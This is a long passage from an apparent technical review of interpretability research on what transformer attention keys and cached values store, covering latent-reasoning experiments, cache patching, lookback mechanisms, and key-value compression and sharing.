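For the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the states are 3, then 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, then 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which becomes 39 after subtracting 50. The model has to form the intermediate state 22 before reaching the answer.

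Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on internal vectors, could decode the intermediate state at all six latent steps. They could not decode the last input from those steps, but several attention heads attended to it directly from the positions where the model prepares its answer.

Liang and Pan then gave the model a wrong input and restored the correct residual stream one position at a time. When the last input was wrong, restoring the latent steps never helped, but restoring the answer position could repair every case. When the second input was wrong, restoring the marker that starts the reasoning could bring back full accuracy. Restoring the first latent step recovered about 80 per cent, the second about 70 per cent, and later steps nothing.

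The late repairs failed even though probes could read the intermediate state at those steps too. By then, the keys and values of the earlier positions already contained the wrong state, and the answer position may have read it from there. Alternatively, the model may not use the later steps in this task. Either way, the fact that probes can read the state at six steps doesn't mean that the answer depends on all six.

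With three updates, most of the trained models formed both intermediate states. With four or more, usually only the last one or two were readable, even when the models were allowed up to 20 latent steps. Liang and Pan explain the shortcut with the arithmetic of remainders. If the modulus is 50, multiplying by 10 turns 50 possible states into only 5, so most of the history no longer matters. A prime modulus never merges states in this way. The table compares CODI with a model that writes out its steps. The second column, which follows from the arithmetic, gives the share of possible inputs that merge states.

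| Modulus | Inputs that merge states | Accuracy of CODI | Accuracy with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0% | 8.7% | 100.0% |
| 43 (prime) | 0% | 8.6% | 28.7% |
| 46 | 51% | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 48 | 66% | 91.1% | 100.0% |
| 49 | 13% | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| 50 | 59% | 44.0% | 100.0% |

CODI does best when the task discards the most information about earlier states. Its low score for modulus 46 is consistent with this, because nearly all of the inputs that merge states merge them only in pairs. For prime moduli, the intermediate states could no longer be read from the latent steps. Information loss may not fully explain the result for 43, because the model with written steps also struggled there.

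The study provides good evidence that the latent steps supply the late intermediate states. But because the researchers patched the residual stream, it doesn't show whether the cached keys or the cached values supply them. The models were also tiny and learned only this artificial task.

### Editing the cache and training on it

In small experiments on the CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B, another researcher averaged the keys and values at each latent step, subtracted one step's average from another's, and added the difference to the cache just before the model answered. Most of these edits led to lower accuracy than adding random vectors did, but a few raised accuracy above that of the unedited model.

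Similar edits to the latent vectors did not help. These edits reach the cache only if the model runs another latent step afterwards. When the researcher ran an extra step after cache edits, they also did no better than random vectors, so the extra step may explain the difference between the two methods. The most helpful cache edits subtracted a later step's average from the second step's average, or an earlier step's average from the sixth step's average. The researcher tried many pairs of steps, so some of the gains may still be due to chance.

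All these edits changed keys and values together. They also mixed keys rotated for different positions, as Pustovit's failed key edits did. Pustovit also points out that adding steering vectors creates a cache that no text could produce. An edit may therefore lower accuracy only because the model can't handle an unfamiliar cache.

The cache can also serve as a training signal. Kuzina, Whatmough and colleagues (2025), in *KAVA*, trained a latent reasoning model to reproduce the keys and values that it has when it writes out its steps. A written solution is usually longer than the 24 latent vectors in their model, so they first kept only 24 key-value pairs per head. They chose pairs by how much attention the answer gave them and by how little their keys repeated one another. If $\tilde K$ and $\tilde V$ are the selected keys and values and $M$ is the number of latent vectors, the added loss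 is

$$\frac{1}{2M}\Big(\lVert \tilde K - K_{\text{latent}} \rVert_p^p + \lVert \tilde V - V_{\text{latent}} \rVert_p^p\Big)$$

where $p$ is 1 or 2. The gain was largest in Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on solutions in ordinary sentences. Accuracy on GSM8K was 44.4 per cent, compared with 20.2 per cent for CODI, 31.5 per cent without any reasoning and 48.5 per cent with written steps.

Cached keys and values evidently hold enough of a written solution to train a model to reason without words. But the loss weights keys and values equally, so the gain doesn't show which of them matters. The loss also measures plain distance, so for keys it counts differences that don't affect attention for any query.

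### Replacing CODI's keys and values separately

*SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026) separates the two most clearly, working mainly with a CODI model based on GPT-2. In one problem, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 13. In the donor problem, she has 11 red balls left and 8 blue ones, which makes 19. Ding and colleagues copied the cached vectors of the latent steps from the donor problem into the first and checked whether 19 became the most probable of a fixed set of candidate answers.

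| Vectors copied from the donor | Donor's answer wins, copied after step 5 | Donor's answer wins, copied after step 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Values | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| Keys and values | 58.3% | 100.0% |

After the sixth and last step, copying the values alone always transfers the answer, while copying the keys alone never does. Copying only the current latent vector then has no effect in this model, as we would expect if the model discards it. After the fifth step, the transfer is less reliable because the model still computes one more latent step from its own original vector.

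Most of the effect came from the values in layers 8 and 9, counting from 0. Values from the last step alone transferred the donor's answer in 20 per cent of cases, while values from the last three or more steps transferred it in at least 98 per cent. No single head was enough to transfer the answer. Values from the eight most important heads in the last four layers transferred it about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for eight random heads. An SAE trained on the values of one head at one step would therefore miss much of the result.

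The values store more than the final answer. Donor problems that shared only the final number with the intended result transferred it much less well. When donors matched on some quantities but not others, the model almost never produced the intended answer in freely generated text. In 87 per cent of those cases it gave a number outside the candidate set, so the copied values disrupted the calculation without supplying the right result. However, a donor problem about books or coins with the same numbers worked almost as well as one about balls.

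Ding and colleagues note that their result shows only that keys are insufficient for the transfer, not that they are unnecessary. As with the relay heads in the vision-language model, the heads can read from the same positions in both runs, so copying the donor's keys may not change where they read. Ding and colleagues also note that copying only keys or only values puts the model in a state it would not normally reach.

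They also set either the cached keys or the cached values of the latent steps to zero. The original answer remained the most probable in 90 per cent of cases with the keys zeroed and in 42.5 per cent with the values zeroed. However, a zeroed key has an attention score of zero, which can leave it with a substantial share of the attention. The heads may therefore have kept reading the values even though the keys no longer guided them.

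Models also differ in where they store the result. Ding and colleagues trained three more GPT-2 models with CODI, which answered 94 to 99 per cent of the problems correctly. In these models, copying the values of layers 8 and 9 transferred the answer in only 5 to 14 per cent of cases. Copying the whole cache transferred it in 87 to 91 per cent, but copying only the latent steps or only the prompt was not enough. The original model's clean result therefore does not apply to CODI models in general.

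Larger models differed even more. In a version of Llama 3 with 1 billion parameters, copying the latent steps transferred the arithmetic answers, and copying only their values was enough for most of these tasks. In a version with 8 billion parameters, copying the latent steps never changed the answer, while copying the prompt's keys and values nearly always did.

This larger model already favoured the right answer before it began its latent steps. Setting the cached vectors of those steps to zero afterwards did not lower accuracy, but zeroing the prompt's cached vectors lowered accuracy on two-step arithmetic to 42 per cent. The model may finish the calculation while it processes the prompt, or it may use the facts in the prompt again when it answers. Either way, the latent steps seem to store nothing necessary for these problems.

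None of these studies trains an SAE on CODI's keys or values, so we don't know whether the values that transferred the answer would break down into recognisable features, such as one for the number of red balls left.

### A quantity can be present without being used

Probes and SAEs can find a result that later tokens never read. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this with a task whose intermediate results are known exactly. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, a transformer has to find the corresponding digit of $N$ in base $B$:

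$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 500$, $B = 7$ and $D = 1$, the quotient is 71.4, which rounds down to 71, and dividing 71 by 7 leaves a remainder of 1. Going by the formula, the model might compute the power, then the quotient, then the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer models, which gave the right digit in 99.8 per cent of new cases.

The prompt lists $N$, $B$ and $D$ in that order, so the token for $D$ can attend to everything needed for the quotient. Linear probes at that token recovered the power with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. A linear formula using only $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached 0.25 and 0.50, respectively. The evidence so far is consistent with the model computing the quotient at this token and passing it on.

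To find out what the model passes on from this token, the researchers replaced the keys and values that the output positions read from it in every layer, but left its residual stream unchanged. The replacements came from problems that each differed from the original in one number and had a different answer.

| Donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100.0% | 0.0% |
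| $B$ | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| $D$ | 0.0% | 99.8% |

From this token, the output positions evidently read only which digit is requested. If they read the quotient from it, a different $N$ or $B$ would also have changed the answer. They read which digit is requested in the early layers. Blocking their attention to the token in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.8 per cent, while blocking it in only the first two layers lowered accuracy to 73 per cent.

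A search for the attention connections the models need gave a similar result. With about 20 per cent of the possible connections, the models still solved 93 per cent of cases, and $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the output positions mostly by separate routes. The models may still compute a quotient at the output positions, where it can stay in the residual stream and need not enter the cache. Darade and Thorat did not determine what happens there.

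The probes were misleading partly because they could read the intermediate quantities fairly well even in networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. An SAE trained on the residual stream at the token for $D$ might find features related to the quotient for the same reason.

The replacement swapped keys and values together, so we can't attribute the result at the digit position to either one alone. Values seem more likely to carry the digit, because the token for $D$ is in the same place in both problems. A key could still convey the digit by changing how much attention the token receives. We also don't know where the quotient gets lost. The key and value matrices may discard it, or they may preserve it and it may go unused at the output positions. Probing the keys and values would distinguish these possibilities.

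In the CODI model based on Llama, the logit lens could decode the intermediate values, and replacing them changed the answer. A feature for an intermediate result needs a causal test of the route by which later tokens would read it.

### Finding the right answer among several

In a multiple-choice question, the content of an answer is separate from the judgement that it is correct. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865), and the model answered "B". Earlier work had traced this output to features for the letter "B" at that option, but could not explain why the model read that option rather than another.

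Kamath and colleagues split the attention scores into pairs of features and found that the heads responsible respond to a "correct answer" feature on the key side. These heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context, because the feature also interacts with the constant part of the query. They do so more strongly when query features indicate that the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. When the heads attend to option B, their OV circuits pass on its letter.

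The researchers tested this by editing only the keys. They weakened the "correct answer" feature at option B and, in two further versions, strengthened it at option A or option C. The model's answer changed with these edits. The letters stayed where they were, so the edits changed which option the heads read but not the letter at each option.

The "correct answer" feature is an intermediate result that the model passes on through keys. The model has to compare 1945 with the question before it can mark the option as correct. The feature seems to arise from features for the question and features for 1945 as the end of the war. Kamath and colleagues could not trace it further because the reconstruction errors of their SAEs obscured the remaining inputs.

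This arrangement resembles the labelling task, in which the keys of the label tokens held the class of a sentence and the values held the label. In both cases, earlier layers had to work out the mark and place it at the token that later heads would read.

### Checking an answer without computing it

A model can sometimes judge an answer without computing the correct one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked whether a banana is a given colour, such as yellow, some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and others do so when they don't. The researchers had expected the model to work out "yellow" and compare it with the stated colour, but they found no clear evidence of this.

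The verdict therefore first appears in the attention weights. If the heads that detect agreement attend to "banana", their OV circuits turn the content there into a feature for plausible properties. The heads that detect disagreement turn much the same content into a feature for statements that don't fit. The content at "banana" doesn't need to include the verdict, because the verdict depends on which heads attend to it.

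The same heads help to check sums. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, and "No" when the 5 is replaced with a 6. At "23", the query has features for numbers spaced 5 apart, which the heads compare with a key feature for "5" or "6". Again, there was no clear sign that the model first computed 23 or 24. It appears to recognise a property the second number should have and check for it.

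Changing an answer from "No" to "Yes" required stronger edits to the heads that detect agreement than changing "Yes" to "No" required to the heads that detect disagreement. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement has to pass several checks before the model accepts it, while one clear mismatch may be enough for the model to reject it.

Failure to find a computed answer is weaker evidence than a failed replacement would be, because the SAEs may have missed a feature for the correct sum. There are also only two examples. Still, these examples make it risky to assume that a model that judges an answer correctly must have stored the correct answer somewhere.

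### Pointers, addresses and payloads

Prakash and colleagues describe a general mechanism, the lookback, that explains how a mark and an answer work together. The model copies reference information to two places. One copy, the address, goes to the token that holds the payload, which is the information the model may use later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model will use the payload. The pointer then shapes the query and the address shapes the key. When the query and key match, the OV circuit moves the payload.

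In their stories, Bob might fill a bottle with beer and Carla a cup with coffee, and the question asks what Carla believes the cup contains. The model marks each character, object and drink as first or second. Three lookbacks use such marks:

| Lookback | Pointer, in the query | Address, in the key | Payload, through the OV circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Marks of the character and object in the question | The same marks, copied to the drink | Mark of the drink |
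| Answer | Mark of the drink | The same mark, at the drink | The drink itself |
| Visibility | Mark of who can see whom | The same mark, at the sentence that says so | Probably the mark of the character who is seen |

The drink's mark has a different role in each of the first two rows. It is the content that attention moves in the binding lookback, and it determines where attention goes in the answer lookback. A feature for "second drink" could therefore matter on the value side in one layer and on the key side in a later one.

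The earlier replacements at the last token showed when the model has the drink's mark and when it has the drink itself. Further experiments on Llama-3-70B-Instruct support the other parts of the account. Prakash and colleagues used a second story with the same two sentences in reverse order and exchanged the residual streams at the drinks, so that each drink received the other's marks. Between layers 33 and 38, this exchange changed the answer to the other drink. The words for the drinks had not changed, so the answer must have depended on the marks.

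The best evidence for a match between two copies comes from stories that state whether one character can see the other. The researchers took the model's internal state from a story in which one character can see the other and put it into one in which neither can. Replacing the state at the sentence about seeing changed the answer in layers 10 to 23. Replacing it at the question changed the answer only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither replacement changed the answer alone, but making both did. We would expect this if those layers hold a pointer at the question and an address at the sentence, because changing only one would stop them from matching. In the labelling task, too, an artificial signal helped only when the experimenters added it at both ends.

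Prakash and colleagues explain that such a scheme would be useful because a model reads the story before the question and can't work out every answer in advance. It can store each drink with enough marks to find it later, whatever the question is.

Each experiment behind this account used 80 cases, with two characters in each story. The experimenters replaced residual stream vectors, which hold the address and the payload together at the same token. It follows from how attention works that the address reaches the answer through keys and the payload through values, but the experimenters did not test this separately. In the vision-language model described earlier, experimenters did replace keys and values separately, and they found the same change of roles. One group of heads used a shape's location in the keys, and the next group read it as a value.

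A token can therefore store an answer in its value vector and the information attention uses to find that answer in its key vector. An SAE trained on the values could have a clear feature for "coffee" without showing that the coffee belongs to Carla's cup. If an SAE were trained on the keys of the same heads, it could show which drink came second but not what the drink was.

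## How much information do keys and values share?

A head's keys and values share some information because both are computed from the same residual stream. But in the ordinary trained models tested so far, values predict only part of what the keys hold. Researchers have also trained models that compute attention scores from the values, and some of these do nearly as well as standard models. This doesn't show that keys and values hold the same information in ordinary models, which aren't trained to work this way.

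### What would count as separate storage

In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions. A head's key matrix reads a 64-dimensional part of it, and its value matrix reads another 64-dimensional part, which may or may not be the same one. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, describe a way to measure such overlap. It finds the smallest angle between a direction in one part and a direction in the other, then the smallest angle at right angles to that pair, and so on. For two $m$-dimensional parts, the overlap is

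$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

Identical parts score $m$, and parts at right angles score 0. Two random 64-dimensional parts of a 768-dimensional space score about 5.3, or 8.3 per cent of the maximum. *Flag Varieties* (2026) applied a similar measure to pairs of heads and found an overlap of 18.8 per cent in trained GPT-2 small and chance-level overlap in an untrained copy. One could make the same comparison between the key and value matrices of one head.

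However, two matrices can read different directions and still obtain the same information. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream marks drinks, another marks things that can spill, and the two nearly always rise together. A key that reads only the first and a value that reads only the second share no directions, but each predicts the other. A more direct test is to fit a predictor of keys from values on some texts and evaluate it on others. Any information it fails to predict may be stored only in the keys, and it affects the model only if queries respond to it.

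The answer also depends on whether the values come from one head or the whole layer. The 12 value vectors in a layer of GPT-2 small contain 768 numbers, as many as the residual stream. If the joined value matrix is invertible, these numbers determine the layer's input and therefore all of its keys. Gao and Xu mention a method called Slim Attention that does the reverse, computing values exactly from cached keys. With grouped-query attention, a layer that reads a 4,096-dimensional stream may have only 1,024 numbers in its values, so they no longer determine the keys.

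Gao and Xu give an exact condition under which a single head without RoPE can compute its usual scores from its values. Every direction that $W_{QK}$ reads on the key side must also be one that $W_V$ reads. When this holds, a new query matrix can replace the old queries and keys without changing any score. Random matrices would almost never meet this condition, and training doesn't guarantee it.

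A value can contain information about a key that a linear map fails to recover. In the first layer of a model with RoPE, for example, a token's identity determines both its value and its pre-rotation key. If every token has a different value, a lookup table could recover that key perfectly from the value.

### Predicting keys from values in trained models

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *BasisKV*, tested linear prediction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their system compresses the values and uses them to help find the parts of a long text that a query should attend to. Let the rows of $K_c$ be the keys before RoPE and the rows of $\hat V_c$ the compressed values, each with its average subtracted. The predictor is the matrix $M$ that solves

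$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}(M)\,\le\, r}\ \lVert K_c - \hat V_c M \rVert^2$$

The rank limit forces the prediction to pass through $r$ numbers per token, 16 in the main experiments. The system adds back the average key, applies RoPE to the prediction, and stores a separate 16-number code for what the prediction misses.

The researchers plot the predictable share of the keys for each layer and call it substantial, but they don't give a single figure for it. Values from all the heads in a layer predicted a head's keys better than that head's own values did, as expected from the dimension count above.

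The next table shows how useful the prediction is when Llama answers questions about texts of 128,000 tokens. The system used the listed information to choose about 2,000 tokens, then computed attention to them with the original keys. The values had 96 of their usual 128 dimensions throughout.

| Information used to choose tokens | Average score on 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 numbers derived from the value | 46.78 |
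| 16 numbers derived from the key | 76.48 |
| Both of these | 79.48 |
| 32 numbers derived from the key | 79.52 |
| No selection, full attention | 82.57 |

Once the system has 16 numbers from the key, adding 16 from the value helps about as much as adding 16 more from the key, so values contain information about where to attend. With only 30 prompts per task, the improvement from adding numbers from the value could be anywhere from 0.8 to 5.2 points. Values alone work much worse, though the loss varies by task. The score on one set of ordinary questions fell from 60.0 to 53.3, while the score on a task that asks for several values fell from 94.2 to 25.0. Values may give a rough idea of what a passage is about but not enough detail to pick out an exact record.

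In *Cache Me If You Must*, Shutova, Malinovskii and colleagues (2025) also found a strong linear dependence between the keys and values of the same layer in Llama-3.2-3B, which they attribute to both being computed from the same input. Their compression method predicts each value from the current layer's key and the previous layer's value, and stores only the prediction error, at about 2 bits per number.

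With both sources, perplexity was 7.03, versus 6.98 for the uncompressed model. Removing either source raised it only to 7.04. The two sources evidently contain much of the same information about the value, so the information a key contains about its value may mostly be general information that stays in the residual stream from one layer to the next. But this is a weak test, because removing the value predictor altogether raised perplexity only to 7.06.

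### Training a model without separate keys

The simplest way to force keys and values to share storage is to make them the same vector. In *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis (2026) found that this raised perplexity by 3.1 per cent in language models with 300 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens. They suggest that the increase is small because keys and values can occupy similar spaces.

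Tripathi, Kumar and Khan (2026), in *Grouped Value Attention*, describe the same change as a failure because the training loss stayed above that of grouped-query attention for the whole run. These results are compatible, since a 3.1 per cent increase in perplexity raises the loss by only 0.03, and a gap that small can still persist throughout training.

Tripathi and colleagues then added a learned linear map $M_h$ for each query head, so that the content part of the key is

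$$k_{j,h} = M_h\,v_j$$

They trained models with about 350 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of web text and averaged accuracy over five tests and three random seeds. In their proposed design, each token also has a separate 16-number key for position. This design scored 44.35 per cent, compared with 44.36 per cent for grouped-query attention, and its cache would be about 47 per cent smaller.

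The tests may be too hard to show a difference between models of this size. On WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the standard model scored 52.5 per cent and the new one 53.4 per cent. The researchers report only a training curve for the version with identical keys and values, so its accuracy can't be compared with these scores.

Gao and Xu match queries directly against values and add a matrix on the query side. The table shows the lowest perplexity each version reached.

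| Architecture and size | Training text | With separate keys | With values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 280 million | 30 million tokens, repeated | 33.71 | 33.84 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 30 million tokens, repeated | 40.99 | 39.22 |
| GPT-2, 557 million | 30 million tokens, repeated | 33.50 | 33.26 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 30 million tokens, repeated | 39.09 | 38.59 |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 30 million tokens, repeated | 34.38 | 33.79 |
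| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 980 million tokens, once | 24.83 | 25.80 |

Models without keys did slightly better in four of the first five rows. But these models trained on the same small collection of Wikipedia text several times and began to overfit. Tying attention scores to the values limits what a model can learn, which can help when there is too little text. In the last row, where the model saw a larger collection once, removing the keys raised perplexity by 3.9 per cent. Average accuracy on six tests was nearly the same, at 35.5 per cent with keys and 35.9 without. Gao and Xu attribute the higher perplexity to slower training, which a longer run could test.

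In their GPT-2 models, the extra matrix doesn't let a head compute anything new. If $W_R$ is the extra matrix, the dot product of query and value is

$$(W_R\,W_Q\,x_i)\cdot v_j$$

A single query matrix equal to $W_R W_Q$ would give the same result, and Gao and Xu merge the two matrices after training. A 280-million-parameter model with identical keys and values, which has only the single query matrix, could therefore compute the same function, but it reached a worse loss. The difference must come from how the models learn rather than from a limit on what a shared vector can hold.

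The maps in *Grouped Value Attention* are different when RoPE rotates the content keys. Several query heads share each value, and the maps let RoPE rotate a different version of that value for each head. The content keys are still linear functions of the values, so they can't contain any information that isn't in the values.

Training can also change what the values contain. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a standard induction head stores information about "Aunt" in the key and about "Sally" in the value. If the head uses one vector as both key and value, training can put both pieces of information in it. The query then matches the part about "Aunt", and the output matrix passes on the part about "Sally". A successful model without keys may therefore store more information in its values than an ordinary model does, with the two kinds of information still in different directions.

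### Why position needs its own path

With RoPE, the score between a query and a content key rebuilt from a value is proportional to

$$q_i^{\top} R^{\,j-i} M\,v_j$$

Without the rotation $R^{\,j-i}$, the model could compute $M^{\top}q_i$ once and compare it with every cached value, but the rotation would require a different adjustment to the query for each distance. The model would have to rebuild the keys at every step or store them, which would lose much of the benefit.

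Multi-head latent attention (MLA), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, avoids this by giving position a separate path. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes, the model compresses the residual stream into one short vector $c_j$ and derives the keys and values of every head from it. For one head,

$$c_j = W_D\,x_j, \qquad k_j^{\text{content}} = W_{UK}\,c_j, \qquad v_j = W_{UV}\,c_j$$

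$$k_j^{\text{position}} = R^{\,j}\,W_{KR}\,x_j$$

The attention score is the match between the content parts of the query and key plus the match between their position parts. The cache contains only $c_j$ and the position key, which all heads share. The position key can also carry content, because it is a rotated projection of the residual stream.

Sharing $c_j$ doesn't force keys and values to use the same information. For example, if $c_j$ has 128 dimensions, $W_{UK}$ could read 64 of them and $W_{UV}$ the other 64.

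S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, tested what the compressed vector contains in an MLA model with 114 million parameters. They trained linear probes on $c_j$, which has 128 dimensions in this model, and on the 512-dimensional residual stream. These are the accuracies at layer 12:

| Property | From the compressed vector | From the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Entity identity (whether the token is a character) | 95.5% | 95.5% |
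| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Exact token | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position, in 16 ranges | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Next token | 19.7% | 40.1% |

The compressed vector keeps some information about position, so the figures support a weaker conclusion than the researchers' claim that it preserves content and discards position. Its accuracy for position is 21.7 per cent, more than three times the 6.25 per cent that guessing would give. Measured above chance, that is about half of the accuracy that the residual stream allows. The compressed vector also keeps about half of the accuracy for the next token, so position isn't the only information that compression removes.

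The result for entities is less impressive than it looks, because the probe had only two possible answers. If few tokens are characters, a probe that always answered "no" would also score well. Testing a random 128-dimensional projection of the residual stream would show how much of each loss comes from having fewer dimensions.

The position path seems to work as intended. One head in layer 3 gave about 97 per cent of its attention to the previous token. This would be hard to do with the rough position information in the compressed vector, so the head probably used the rotated key. But the study covers one training run and has no matching model with standard attention. It therefore can't show that MLA caused the separation, or that the keys and values of ordinary models divide content and position in the same way.

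*Latent Multi-Head Attention for Small Language Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence that the position path is useful. In six-layer models whose compressed vector was half as wide as the residual stream, adding RoPE lowered validation loss from 2.621 to 2.569 at width 256 and from 2.194 to 2.154 at width 512.

RoPE therefore adds one kind of position information to keys but not to values. Values can still carry information about order that earlier layers computed, such as the marks for "first" and "second" drink that Prakash and colleagues found.

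### Converting ordinary models to shared storage

Converting a trained model to MLA comes closer to testing what its keys and values already share. In *Towards Economical Inference*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) kept RoPE only in the coordinate pairs that contributed most to attention scores. They replaced the value matrix and the rest of the key matrix with a joint low-rank approximation, then briefly trained the converted model.

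| Model | Further training | Standard attention | Converted, cache 81% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 135 million | 2.25 billion tokens | 44.25% | 41.84% |
| SmolLM, 360 million | 2.25 billion tokens | 49.63% | 46.94% |
| SmolLM, 1.7 billion | 6 billion tokens | 55.93% | 54.65% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 6 billion tokens | 60.22% | 59.61% |

The percentages are average accuracies on six tests. The larger models lost less accuracy, but the two smallest already used grouped-query attention and so had less duplication to remove.

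Ji and colleagues also found that compressing the key and value matrices together worked better than compressing them separately with half the dimensions each. They take this as a sign that joint compression preserves interactions between keys and values, but it could also happen with no overlap between the two. If keys need 40 directions and values need 80, a joint approximation with 120 can cover both. An even split gives each 60, which is 20 more than the keys need and 20 fewer than the values need. The joint approximation can never have more error in the weights than the split one.

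Weight error is a poor guide to how much a change to the weights will hurt the model's predictions. *CARE* (2026) removed groups of directions from Llama-3-8B's attention matrices and found that removing stronger directions did not always raise perplexity more. Its method therefore accounts for how often the model uses each direction on real text.

The further training also limits what a conversion can show, because it lets the model move information between its keys and values. The accuracy of a converted model is therefore evidence of how well it adapted to shared storage, not of how much its keys and values had in common beforehand. Ji and colleagues consider conversion without any training impractical. For Llama 2, the further training used only 0.3 per cent as much text as the original training, so this model can learn to work with shared storage fairly quickly.
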